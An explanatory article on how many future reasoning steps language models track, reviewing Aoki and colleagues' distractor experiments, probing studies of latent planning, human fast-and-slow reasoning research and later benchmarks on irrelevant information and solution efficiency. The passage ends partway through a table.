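# Heuristics and look-ahead in language-model reasoning: how many future steps do models track?

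## What does it mean for a language model to look ahead?

A language model is a neural network that continues a text. Given an arithmetic or logic problem, it usually writes several intermediate steps and then an answer. Look-ahead is the number of future steps that influence the model's choice of its current step. A model with a lot of look-ahead would choose a step because of where it leads, while a model with none would choose whichever step seems most fitting at the moment. Interest in look-ahead grew after *First Heuristic Then Rational* (Aoki, Kudo and colleagues, 2024) reported that models rely on superficial cues early in a solution and choose steps more purposefully near the end.

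### How a model writes

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. To produce one token, the network runs once through its layers in order, which is called a forward pass. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 64 layers. At every layer, the network holds a vector of numbers for each token so far, called the token's hidden state at that layer. A mechanism called attention lets the computation at the newest token use the hidden states of earlier tokens. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and starts the next pass.

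A forward pass contains a fixed amount of computation, however hard the question. Calculations that depend on one another have to fit into the layers in sequence, so the number of layers limits how many a pass can complete. A model can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results. Once it has written that Walter has 7 apples, the 7 enters the next pass at the bottom layer, and the model can use every layer to build on it. The intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer are its chain of thought. Developers train some models, known as reasoning models, to write very long chains of thought.

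Training can teach a language model to prepare for later tokens, even though each pass outputs only one. Training adjusts the network to reduce its error summed over all positions in a text, and the hidden states at position 10 feed into the predictions at positions 11, 12 and 50. Training therefore adjusts the computation at position 10 partly to reduce the error at position 50.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguished two ways that hidden states at earlier positions could help a model predict later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes features that don't help predict the next token but are useful for later ones. In breadcrumbs, the features that best predict the next token also happen to help with later tokens. To tell the two apart, they trained "myopic" models, blocking the gradients that would normally flow from later errors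 to earlier positions. Breadcrumbs can still arise in a myopic model, but its training does not encourage pre-caching. The difference in error between a myopic model and an ordinary one therefore measures pre-caching.

They first built an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each position, a small two-layer network receives a random number x and a random switch. It has to output x when the switch is off and the sum of sin(10x) over the ten preceding numbers when the switch is on. A network this small can easily compute one sine at a time, but computing ten at once is hard. The sine of the current number is never part of the current output, so a network that computes it does so only for later positions. When the switch was on 30% of the time, the ordinary network's error was 0.003 and the myopic network's was 1.03, compared with 1.26 for a network that always outputs zero. Ordinary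 training led to pre-caching even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, in which case about 90% of the stored values are never used.

The result was weaker for natural language. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the error was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a version that could not use earlier tokens. The myopic model kept about 94 percent of the benefit of context, which favors the breadcrumbs explanation. In a second family of models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic training widened with size. Even the largest of these is much smaller than current models, so the trend matters more than the GPT-2 figure. The experiment shows that a model can generate one token at a time and still prepare for later ones. However, it measures look-ahead in tokens, and one step of reasoning may take dozens of them.

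### Useful steps and tempting ones

A short word problem brings out the difference between steps that serve the answer and steps that only resemble the question:

- Peggy has 5 apples.
- Judy's mother has 3 fewer apples than Peggy.
- Judy has 2 more apples than Peggy.
- How many apples does Judy have?

The solution needs only two lines, that Peggy has 5 and that Judy therefore has 7. The premise about Judy's mother is a distractor, meaning that it is true but not needed for the answer. A step is goal-directed if the model chooses it because the answer requires it. Aoki and colleagues call such steps rational. A heuristic is a simple rule that selects the next step from surface cues, such as "use a sentence that contains a name from the question." Here, both the needed premise about Judy and the distractor fit that rule. A correct step is therefore weak evidence that the model was working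 toward the answer, because a heuristic often selects the same step. Experimenters have to construct problems in which the heuristic and the goal-directed choice select different steps.

This problem is too short to require much foresight, since the useful premise after Peggy's is the one that answers the question. Aoki and colleagues illustrate their task with a slightly longer problem, in which Walter has 2 more apples than Peggy, Judy has 2 more than Walter, and the other premises are unchanged. Once the model has written that Peggy has 5 apples, it can work out either Walter's number or Judy's mother's, but neither is the answer. The reason to choose the mother is that her premise contains the name "Judy", which is also in the question. The only reason to choose Walter is that the next step, working out Judy's number, requires his.

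Such a problem can be solved by working forward or backward. Working forward means deriving whatever follows from the known facts. Peggy's 5 gives Walter 7 and Judy's mother 2, and Walter's 7 gives Judy 9. This finds the answer, but it also computes the mother's number, which the question doesn't require. Working backward means starting from the question. Judy's number depends on Walter's, Walter's depends on Peggy's, and Peggy's is given, so the search never reaches Judy's mother. But the backward search finds the steps in the reverse of the order in which a solution states them. To write Walter's line because Judy's number depends on it, the writer must already have found that connection.

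Aoki and colleagues make this precise with a distance to the answer, d, the smallest number of steps still needed. In the longer problem, d is 3 at the start, 2 after Peggy's line, 1 after Walter's and 0 after Judy's. Computing the mother's apples does not change d. Neither does restating Walter's premise before the model has written Peggy's number, because the model cannot yet resolve that premise. A solution is minimal if every step lowers d, so that no step is unnecessary.

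A model that takes the detour through Judy's mother can still reach the correct answer, 9, but it needs look-ahead to leave the detour out. With four premises, the detour adds only one unnecessary line. In a puzzle where every position allows three moves, however, there are 59,049 different sequences of ten moves, so deriving everything is no longer sensible.

A model can also write out the backward search, first stating that it needs Walter's number to find Judy's. It can then use the written plan in later passes. Latent planning is working out future steps inside the network without writing them down. When a task lets the model write only restated premises, as this one does, the model can plan only latently.

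### Four measures of look-ahead

Researchers who report how many steps a model tracks have measured at least four different quantities.

1. The distance at which a future need still affects the next written step. An experimenter places a tempting distractor beside a useful premise, varies the distance to the answer and records which one the model takes. The unit is a written step of reasoning, and the evidence comes entirely from what the model writes.

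2. The future content that a probe can read from hidden states. A probe is a small predictor that researchers train to recover some piece of information from those vectors. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes to predict the next eight tokens, the final answer and the length of the whole chain of thought. They describe what they found as a myopic horizon, meaning that hidden states mostly support the immediate next move.

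3. The number of dependent steps that the network can complete inside one forward pass. The usual test is to demand an answer with no chain of thought. Xu and colleagues did so on Parity, which asks whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence, and on Cycle, which asks whether a list of links connects two points. Accuracy was close to chance.

4. The depth of a written search that changes a decision. A model playing a board game may write out its own move, the opponent's reply and its own next move, each of which counts as one ply. The measure is how many plies deep a consequence can lie and still alter the move the model finally makes, a quantity that psychologists also estimate for human players.

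These numbers can differ. A model that counts digits in writing can solve Parity, since each step requires only the running count and the next digit. Xu and colleagues could not read the final answer from the hidden states until the count was almost finished. The model could still solve the task with this short horizon because working forward through the digits involves no wasted steps. In the apple problem, a model with the same horizon could waste a step on Judy's mother.

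A model can write out a deep search while doing only shallow computation in each forward pass, and its final decision may not depend on the deeper steps. For example, a reasoning model might explore a game eight plies deep and then play the move that looked best after one. Counting the plies in the text would overstate the look-ahead behind that decision.

Research on rhyming couplets also shows that a plan can be readable from a hidden state without affecting the output. The task is to complete a two-line poem so that the second line rhymes with the first. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses two tests for whether a hidden state contains the coming rhyme. The weaker test requires a probe to predict the rhyme word substantially better from that position than from others. In the stricter test, researchers replace the hidden state with one from a run that was heading for a different rhyme, and the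 output must shift toward the new rhyme. A state can pass the weaker test and fail the stricter one because a vector may contain information that no later computation uses.

Even a rhyme that passes the stricter test may have no effect on the words before it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces the computation in larger models and finds that they begin the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line end direct attention back to the first line, which supplies the rhyme sound. The models can retrieve the sound this late because most words in a line of verse do not depend on the final one. In a chain of arithmetic, the middle steps cannot be skipped this way because the last step needs their result as input.

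For this reason *What's the plan?* (2026) counts planning as successful only if it has two parts. Early hidden states must represent the goal word and help to cause it, which the paper calls forward planning, and the words in between must make that goal more likely, which it calls backward planning. It reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. That is hard to square with last-moment retrieval, unless models differ a good deal or the influence on the middle words is slight. (Forward and backward here refer to positions in the text, and have nothing to do with working forward from facts or backward from a question.)

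### Quick answers and deliberation in people

The contrast between heuristic and goal-directed steps borrows from the psychology of human reasoning, where researchers have long distinguished fast, effortless processes (System 1) from slow, effortful ones (System 2). *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) gives the standard example. Someone pays $1.10 in total for a bat and a ball. The bat is a dollar more expensive than the ball, and the task is to find the ball's price. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but the correct answer is 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the difference would be only 90 cents.

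Frederick combined this problem with two similar ones and gave them to 3,428 people, mostly students. A third of them solved none and 17 percent solved all three. The wrong answer seems to have come first even to people who ended with the right one, since they often crossed out 10 cents beside 5 cents in the margins, and never the other way round. People who answered 10 cents also thought the problem was easier. They estimated that 92 percent of others would solve it, while those who answered correctly estimated 62 percent.

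Later work has complicated the view that people begin with an intuition and then correct it by deliberating. Deliberation helps, but much sound reasoning happens without it. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) reviews experiments in which people answer twice, once immediately and once after as much thought as they like. Experimenters impose a deadline, a memory task or both to keep deliberation out of the first answer. People whose final answer is correct often gave that answer the first time. In a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll that De Neys cites, such constraints lowered accuracy on a range of these problems only from 62 to 52 percent.

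Aoki and colleagues call the behavior of their models somewhat human-like, and it does follow a similar order, with shortcuts first and goal-directed reasoning later. The cause may be quite different. A person who corrects 10 cents to 5 in the bat-and-ball problem is reconsidering one question, whereas the models shift away from shortcuts as they move through the steps of a solution. A fixed limit on look-ahead could produce that shift without any change of method. The model would pick the useful premise when the answer is close enough, and one with a familiar name when the answer is too far off.

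## Do models use shortcuts early in a solution and aim at the goal later?

Aoki and colleagues presented their study at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, in November 2024. They tested Google's PaLM2, Meta's Llama2-13B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All four are now far behind the best models, and none was a reasoning model. They still concluded that language models in general "track only a limited number of future steps."

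Each problem in the study consists of premises and a question. A premise either states a person's number directly or gives it relative to someone else's. The model reads four solved examples and then writes its own solution. At each step it picks a premise and restates it, filling in any number that earlier steps have established. Aoki and colleagues recorded only which premise the model picked and ignored arithmetic errors, since a model can pick the right premises and still add incorrectly.

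In the apple problem with Walter, several routes lead to Judy's 9 apples. The table follows the distance to the answer, d, along three of them:

| Order in which the model picks premises | d at the start and after each step | Minimal solution? |
|---|---|---|
| Peggy, Walter, Judy | 3, 2, 1, 0 | Yes |
| Peggy, Judy's mother, Walter, Judy | 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 | No |
| Walter, Peggy, Walter, Judy | 3, 3, 2, 1, 0 | No |

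The second and third routes each include one unnecessary step. The solved examples in the prompt include none, so a model that follows them should not add any.

### Three surface cues

The study covers three cues that earlier research found neural networks use. A model using overlap prefers premises that contain the name in the question. A model using position prefers premises near the beginning of the problem, and one using negation avoids sentences containing words like "doesn't."

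The first experiment tested whether these cues make a model more likely to use a distractor. The researchers gave each problem an irrelevant sentence that matched none of the cues, then changed the sentence to match one of them. In a problem about how far James runs, for example, the plain distractor might describe someone else's sprints, while the overlap version would describe the sprints of James's mother. They used 76 problems adapted from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and artificial four-step problems generated from a template. The table gives the percentage of problems in which a model used the distractor at least once.

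| Model and problems | Plain | Overlap | Position | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM2, GSM8K | 18.4 | 57.9 | 19.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama2, GSM8K | 43.2 | 69.7 | 50.0 | 14.5 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 35.5 | 67.1 | 36.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 21.1 | 35.5 | 22.4 | 21.1 |
| PaLM2, artificial | 10.3 | 42.3 | 12.0 | 4.3 |
| Llama2, artificial | 32.6 | 67.7 | 33.0 | 41.7 |
| GPT-3.5, artificial | 21.0 | 15.0 | 49.0 | 0.0 |
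| GPT-4, artificial | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Overlap had the largest effect. On GSM8K it raised the rate for every model, and for PaLM2 it more than tripled it. On the artificial problems it did the same for PaLM2 and Llama2, but GPT-3.5 went the other way, choosing the overlap distractor in 15.0 percent of problems against 21.0 percent for the plain one. GPT-4 almost never used a distractor there. (Its 0.01 percent would take thousands of problems to produce, so it is probably a proportion, 1 percent, printed as a percentage.)

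The evidence for the other two cues is patchy. On GSM8K, the effect of position was only 1.3 percentage points for PaLM2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which is one problem out of 76. Only GPT-3.5 on the artificial problems showed a large position effect. Llama2 used negated distractors more often than plain ones on the artificial problems, which is the opposite of avoiding negation. It used them much less often than plain ones on GSM8K, but there the negated sentence also changed the topic. For example, a problem about running included a sentence that James doesn't have 3 apples. A model might ignore such a sentence because it is off topic rather than because it is negated.

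The GSM8K rates may also be somewhat too high. The researchers counted a distractor as used if its numbers appeared in the solution, which can happen by coincidence. In the artificial problems, they looked for the name of the distractor's subject, which is less likely to appear by chance.

Using a distractor did not always lead to a wrong answer. On the artificial problems, the overlap cue quadrupled PaLM2's use of distractors, but its accuracy fell only from 60.0 to 58.7 percent. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 81.6 to 64.5 percent with overlap distractors, perhaps because a stray number is easier to mix into a free-form calculation. The experiments therefore measure how efficiently models choose steps, which is related to accuracy but distinct from it.

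The solved examples in the prompt might have taught the models these habits. To check, Aoki and colleagues rewrote the examples so that following a cue led to the right solution. PaLM2 and GPT-4 hardly changed, and GPT-3.5 used position distractors less, but Llama2's use of them rose from 33.0 to 93.3 percent. So Llama2, at least, readily copied a pattern from its prompt.

### Measuring the pull of a cue at each step

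The main experiment tested when in a solution the cues have the most influence. A single distractor might fit some steps better than others, so the researchers built problems with a matched distractor at each step they measured. The useful premise and its distractor both refer to the person in the previous step, just as Walter's premise and the mother's premise both mention Peggy. In the overlap version, the distractor is about a relative or neighbor of the person in the question. In the position version, the distractors come earlier in the text than the useful premises. The researchers left out negation here because a model that avoids a negated distractor late in a solution may be doing so for the right reason.

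Every problem needed five steps, and each version had 300 problems. The template contained five useful premises, three matched distractors and eight other irrelevant premises, which the researchers added to even out how often each name appeared. Before each measured choice, they gave the model the correct solution up to that point and let it continue, so that an early mistake would not affect later measurements.

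The result is a ratio r. If D is the number of times a model picks the distractor and C the number of times it picks the useful premise, then

r = D / (D + C).

Suppose that in 300 problems a model picks the distractor 120 times, the useful premise 80 times and something else 100 times. Then r is 120/200, or 0.6. The 100 other choices are excluded, so r measures the model's preference between the distractor and the useful premise, not how often it goes wrong. A model that chose between the two at random would score 0.5.

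The paper prints the formula as D/C but says chance is 0.5, although random choice would make D/C equal to 1. If the plotted values follow the printed formula, a score of 0.5 would mean that the model chose the useful premise two times out of three.

The paper plots the ratio r without printing the values. The ratio was generally higher the further the step was from the answer, and typically above 0.5. This trend was clearest for PaLM2 and GPT-4 and less regular for Llama2 and GPT-3.5. If 0.5 is chance, a model that couldn't tell which premise leads to the answer would choose each about equally often, so when the ratio is above 0.5, something must have made the model favor the distractor.

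GPT-4's slope is surprising because the model hardly ever used a distractor in the first experiment's artificial problems. Those problems had four steps and one irrelevant sentence, while those in the main experiment had five steps and eleven irrelevant sentences. Any limit on GPT-4's look-ahead seen here may therefore depend on how much irrelevant information the problem contains.

Aoki and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with eight plain distractors for every one that matched a cue. If the cue had no influence, about one in nine of the distractors the models chose would have matched it, but the actual share was higher. The models made more correct choices as they got closer to the answer. They also chose fewer distractors, except for GPT-3.5 with overlap. Aoki and colleagues suggest that the extra sentences drew GPT-3.5's attention away from the cue. However, GPT-3.5 also chose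 overlap distractors less often than plain ones in the first experiment, so it may not have favored the question's name in problems of this kind.

The trend also appears in shorter problems. In a Japanese conference paper from March 2024, *言語モデルの思考連鎖的推論における探索戦略の動的変化* (roughly, "dynamic change of search strategy in chain-of-thought reasoning"), Aoki, Kudo and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 problems with three-step solutions and measured all three steps. Both models took the minimal route more often at later steps, and GPT-4 was better at finding it from the start.

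### Distance to the answer or position in the solution?

The five-step experiment measures only three choices because the researchers excluded the first and last steps for their "special properties." The template suggests that they excluded the first step because it has no previous person for a matched distractor to mention, and the last because its useful premise contains the name in the question, which makes the overlap cue favor the correct choice.

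A more serious problem is that every solution has the same length. Just before step t of a solution with n steps, the distance to the answer is

d = n − t + 1.

With n fixed at 5, the distance to the answer, d, is always 4 at step 2, 3 at step 3 and 2 at step 4. Each step number has only one distance, so the effects of the two can't be separated. The models may have chosen better at later steps because the answer was nearer, or because of something else that changes as a solution goes on.

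One such thing is the text that the researchers supplied. By step 4, the model has seen three correct steps, compared with one at step 2. In the overlap version, none of these steps concerns a relative such as Judy's mother. A model that continued this pattern would increasingly avoid relatives without looking ahead, and Llama2's reaction to the rewritten examples makes that plausible. This explanation is less convincing for the position results, because the wording of a supplied step doesn't show that it comes from late in the problem.

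The search also shrinks as the solution proceeds. In the printed template, 15 other people's numbers depend, directly or indirectly, on the first person's number, ten on the second person's and four on the third's. A model working forward would therefore have fewer possibilities to consider with each step. In their Japanese paper, Aoki and colleagues suggest that models find the shortest path once the search space has narrowed. For a model working backward, the search never branches, because each person's number depends directly on only one other person's. It would have to follow four links at step 2, three at step 3 and two at step 4.

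The three distractors also differ in the printed template. Other premises build on the first two, but none builds on the third. A model that looked one premise beyond each option could reject the third as a dead end but still accept the other two. The researchers intended to balance how often the names appeared, so the printed template may contain an error that the data don't. If the data have the same imbalance, it would lower r at the step closest to the answer.

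Problems of several lengths would separate distance from step number. The table shows d just before three different steps:

| Length of solution | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 3 | 1 | – |
| 6 steps | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 steps | 7 | 5 | 3 |

If the choice depends only on distance, r should be the same wherever d is 3, whether that is at step 2, 4 or 6. If it depends only on step number, r should be the same throughout each column. If both matter, a statistical model that includes both could estimate their separate effects. The problems would all need the same number of premises and similar branches leading away from each choice. The final step would again have to be left out because of the name in the question.

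In a simpler test, researchers could state the third person's number as a premise and supply only the line that repeats it, instead of supplying three solved steps. The remaining problem and the distance would be unchanged, but the model would be at step 2 instead of step 4. If r stayed low, the earlier steps could not be the reason.

Using existing problems of different lengths instead would risk confusing a step's position with the number of steps after it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports how often an error carried through to the answer after researchers disturbed a step in a chain of thought. The rate was 33.5 percent for early steps, 27.4 percent for middle steps and 22.5 percent for late ones. But early steps also have more steps after them. Among cases with three or four steps remaining, the decline disappeared, with rates of 29.4, 23.1 and 30.6 percent.

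The reason was the mix of tasks. Late steps that still had three or four steps after them came disproportionately from BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, where errors carried through in 38.1 percent of such cases, compared with 4.8 percent on GSM8K. Task difficulty had more influence than position, so a test of look-ahead should vary length within a single kind of problem.

*CRiT-QA* (2026) provides nearly suitable material. Its questions require two, three or four connected facts, known as hops, and it adds one misleading chain of facts starting from each hop. GPT-4o's score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 52.78 on two-hop questions to 47.87 on three-hop and 36.53 on four-hop questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 44.89 percent of two-hop, 45.13 percent of three-hop and 40.74 percent of four-hop questions exactly right. But questions with more hops also contain more misleading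 chains, and these scores don't show where a model left the correct chain. Recording the hop where it left would give a counterpart to r at several distances.

### Switching between two modes or sliding along a scale

Even if distance turns out to be the cause, Aoki and colleagues do not say how many steps "a limited number of future steps" means. If a model could track exactly two steps ahead, r would be low at d = 2 and equally high at d = 3 and d = 4. A gradual rise would suggest something other than a fixed limit.

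r could rise gradually with distance even if a model has no fixed horizon and uses the same method throughout. Suppose the model always works backward from the question and follows each link correctly 80 percent of the time. It then completes the trace in 64 percent of cases at distance 2, 51 percent at distance 3 and 41 percent at distance 4. If every failed trace ends with the distractor, r is 0.36, 0.49 and 0.59, so the model seems to become more purposeful as it approaches the answer.

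Prystawski and Goodman (2025), in *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, tested a similar idea in people. They showed participants a machine with five lights connected in a row. Any two neighboring lights were either always in the same state or always in opposite states. Participants learned these connections from neighboring pairs and then had to predict any light from any other. Half of the 162 people in the analysis had five seconds per prediction, and the rest had no time limit.

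If people have one mode for careful reasoning and another for quick responses, time pressure should mainly harm predictions about distant lights, because participants had practiced the neighboring pairs but a distant pair requires several steps. The researchers registered this expectation in advance.

Time pressure also made predictions about neighboring lights much less accurate. The effect was slightly larger than for distant lights, where accuracy was already closer to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Among distant pairs, accuracy was lower at three or four steps than at two, and the researchers found no sign that time pressure changed that difference.

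Prystawski and Goodman explain this as step-by-step reasoning with more errors in each step. Because a light is either on or off, two errors cancel out, and a prediction is correct if the number of errors is even. With an error rate p per step, the probability of a correct prediction after n steps is

(1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ) / 2.

When p = 0.1, accuracy falls from 90 percent after one step to 82, 76 and 70 percent after two, three and four steps. When p = 0.3, it falls from 70 percent to 58, 53 and 51 percent. Hurrying raises p, so it can lower accuracy without any change of method.

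They then reproduced the pattern in small eight-layer language models. They trained the models on neighboring pairs of lights and had them predict each light along the path in turn. To imitate time pressure, they took the prediction from an earlier layer, so that the model did less computation at each step. Predictions from earlier layers were generally less accurate at every distance. Those from layer 4 resembled the responses of the people under time pressure, and those from layer 6 resembled the responses of the people without it.

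This makes a sliding scale plausible, but the task has no tempting shortcut, which is the most important feature of the apple problems. The connections were also visible throughout, leaving little doubt about which step to take next, and the researchers made the networks go through the correct intermediate lights. The experiment therefore concerns errors in carrying out steps rather than the errors in choosing steps that Aoki's experiment examines. Prystawski and Goodman note that other explanations could fit the human results, such as careful reasoning that stops when time runs out. They propose a version in which some lights are on more often than others, which would give people a shortcut.

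The averages from the apple problems also don't show whether models switch between using shortcuts and aiming at the goal or shift gradually from one to the other. Aoki and colleagues had the models give their most probable continuation instead of sampling, so an r of 0.6 means that the model picked the distractor in 60 percent of the problems where it picked one of the pair. It does not show how close the choice was in any one problem. Researchers could look at the probabilities that a model assigns to the two premises. If the model switches, it should assign a much higher probability to one premise in most problems, and the favored premise should change from the distractor to the other in more problems as the answer gets closer. If the model shifts gradually, the probabilities within each problem should change gradually too.

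A model may also use one of several distinct methods in each solution, while its probability of choosing each method changes gradually across problems. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) used a language model to sort solutions by strategy into "permutation" (roughly, going through combinations) and "elimination" (roughly, ruling out candidates). The sorting agreed with human labels in 86 percent of 100 test cases. The models used elimination more for some kinds of problem than for others, which the paper describes with a fitted probability that changes gradually. But sorting solutions into two categories will produce two apparent methods even if the models don't have two distinct ones. These shifts also occur between problems, while Aoki's occur within a single solution.

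### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have repeated the main experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. Researchers still test newer models with irrelevant facts, but they don't match a distractor to each step, so they can't tell whether models rely on cues less as they work through a problem. A few studies offer indirect evidence.

*Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) compared the number of hops in models' reasoning with the number each question required. On four-hop questions, 73 percent of responses from a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, fell into a category for unnecessary hops. The figure was 45 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had performed well on questions of up to three hops, and for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The extra hops could mean that models lose track of the shortest route when the answer is far away, but the category also includes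 responses that continued past the answer, which can happen without a failure of look-ahead.

Longer chains of thought seem to follow a similar order. *AbductionBench* (2026) examined eight models on problems that require explaining some evidence. The models mentioned observations mostly in the first fifth of the chain, while a rating called step directionality peaked in the last fifth. But the study measures position as a percentage of the whole chain, so the last fifth is always both closest to the end and furthest from the beginning. Like the five-step problems, it can't show which of these two distances matters. An argument from evidence to explanation would also naturally begin with observations, even if the model knew the explanation from the start.

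Incorrect chains did contain more unresolved contradictions than correct ones from the first steps. Similarly, *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that when the first step of a reasoning model's chain pointed to a wrong answer, the final answer was likely to be wrong. Hard problems could cause both errors, so this doesn't prove that the first step caused the wrong answer. The finding also concerns wrong first steps, whereas the detours in the apple problems produce true statements from which a model can recover.

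A later paper from Aoki's group, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026), examined models' internal computation instead of their text. It found that on controlled arithmetic problems, models had not worked out the answer when they finished reading the question, and computed intermediate results as they wrote the chain. This fits with limited look-ahead but doesn't establish it, because a model could choose its steps without calculating the answer. For example, it could find that Judy's number depends on Walter's, and Walter's on Peggy's, without adding anything up. Small models trained on word problems can plan a whole solution before they begin writing, so this kind of network isn't inherently limited to planning a few steps ahead.

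## Does irrelevant information still lead newer models astray?

An irrelevant fact can lead a model to a wrong answer or only to an unnecessary step. Most tests of newer models measure only wrong answers. Such errors have nearly disappeared in the strongest models on short, tidy problems, but unnecessary steps were still common in 2025.

### From misleading steps to near-perfect scores

Evidence that models choose steps badly is older than the apple problems. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT on PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems. In one problem, Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, carnivores are mammals and no carnivore is herbivorous. The model has to decide whether Fae is not herbivorous. After writing that Fae is a carnivore, it can conclude that Fae is a mammal, a valid step that Saparov and He call misleading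 because it does not lead to the answer. Many of their problems replaced words like "cat" with invented ones like "wumpus", so that a model could not rely on facts about animals from its training.

On five-step problems with invented words, 93.2 percent of the best model's steps followed strictly from earlier ones. When a proof failed, the first departure from the correct route was usually a valid but misleading step. The model sometimes returned to the correct route, but the longer it stayed off, the less likely it was to return. Such detours often led these early models to wrong answers.

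Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, found a similar weakness in arithmetic. They wrote many versions of 100 grade-school problems, each with one irrelevant sentence added. With chain of thought, the accuracy of OpenAI's Codex fell from 95.0 to 72.4 percent, and it solved every version of only 6 of the 100 problems. Accuracy was 68.3 percent when the added sentence was about someone like "Jeanne's neighbor" in a problem about Jeanne, and 76.6 percent when it used an unrelated name. The sentence's topic mattered more, with accuracy at 63.1 percent when it matched the problem's topic and 80.7 percent when it didn't.

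Part of the overall drop may come from how the researchers chose the problems. They kept only those that at least one of their prompting methods had already solved, so the 95.0 percent probably includes some lucky correct answers that any change of wording could undo.

Simple changes recovered much of the lost accuracy. Accuracy rose to 77.8 percent when the prompt told Codex it could ignore irrelevant information, and to 88.1 percent when the researchers took the most common answer from 20 attempts. Codex could nearly always find the right solution, since at least one of the 20 attempts was correct for 99.7 percent of the problems, but it did not choose that solution reliably.

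*Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025) also uses PrOntoQA, testing leading models from three dates. The 300 true-or-false problems contain distractors and deliberately false premises, like "all mammals are cats." The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score about 50.

| Date | Model | Plain prompt | With one worked example |
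|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | GPT-3 | 47 | 66 |
| December 2023 | Gemini (original release) | 48 | 74 |
| December 2023 | GPT-4 | 83 | 94 |
| September 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 73.3 | 92 |
| September 2024 | Claude (2024 model) | 83 | 85 |
| September 2024 | GPT-4o | 93.3 | 93 |
| June 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 94.3 | 91.7 |
| June 2025 | o3 | 96.7 | 100 |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.7 | 98.7 |

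With a plain prompt, the 2023 models usually answered only "True" or "False", so some of the later improvement came from models writing out their steps. Given a worked example, GPT-4 already did as well as any of the 2024 models. The 2025 reasoning models scored nearly perfectly.

However, these problems needed at most three steps, while Saparov and He's needed up to five. McGinness and Baumgartner also checked whether each correct response contained every required step, but not whether it contained extra ones, so a model that derived every possible fact about Fae before answering would have received full marks.

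### Counting the unnecessary steps

Opedal, Zengaffinen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?*, measured detours directly. They generated each word problem from a formal proof, so they knew in advance which facts the answer required. Their proofs contain the facts the problem states and those the solver derives from them, and the shortest proof has the fewest facts. They built each problem to have exactly one shortest proof, and proved that the irrelevant facts they added never create another proof as short.

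A program then matches each sentence of a model's solution to a fact. This works because the prompt contains five worked solutions in a fixed style, which the model is supposed to copy. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, the program was right about 99.2 percent of the facts. It ignores repetitions. The efficiency of a solution is

efficiency = number of facts in the shortest proof / number of facts in the model's proof.

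In the apple problem with Walter, the shortest proof has five facts:

1. Peggy has 5 apples (stated).
2. Walter has 2 more apples than Peggy (stated).
3. Walter has 7 apples (derived).
4. Judy has 2 more apples than Walter (stated).
5. Judy has 9 apples (derived).

A model that also works out how many apples Judy's mother has adds two facts, the premise about her and the result that she has 2 apples, so its efficiency is 5/7, or 71 percent. A model that only repeats the premise about her scores 5/6, or 83 percent. To distinguish these cases, Opedal and colleagues also calculate efficiency from derived facts alone, which gives the first model 2/3, or 67 percent, and the second 100 percent.

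Many other studies measure efficiency by counting tokens, which doesn't separate unnecessary steps from wordiness. The measure here depends on whether the answer needs each fact in the solution, so a wordy solution can still be perfectly efficient.

### Right answers with wasted steps

Opedal and colleagues tested four models on 500 problems. They then added a single irrelevant fact, a connected chain of irrelevant facts with its own conclusion, or three such chains. Longer problems may be harder whatever they contain, so they also wrote control problems of the same length in which the answer depends on every fact. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the hardest version.

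| Model | Original problems | With three irrelevant chains | Controls of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0 | 41.0 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.8 | 23.5 | 30.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 63.4 | 50.1 | 65.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4 | 97.6 | 98.6 |

Llama's accuracy fell by 24 percentage points with the irrelevant chains and by about half as much on the controls. The 11.4-point difference is probably a cautious estimate of how much the irrelevant chains reduced accuracy, because the controls also require more steps than the original problems. QwQ-32B's results are harder to interpret, since it did better on the controls than on the shorter originals. DeepSeek-R1 was almost always right, and the one-point difference between its last two scores is within the margin of error.

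The results for efficiency are different. The researchers varied how much the irrelevant chains had in common with the question. For a question about how many telescopes Bernhard has, the chains could mention telescopes, Bernhard, or telescopes belonging to someone like "Bernhard's student". In the version without overlap, they mentioned neither Bernhard nor telescopes, but did mention related objects, such as binoculars. The table gives efficiency in percent for problems with three irrelevant chains, counting only those that the model answered correctly.

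| Model and what counts | No overlap | Same object | Same person | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
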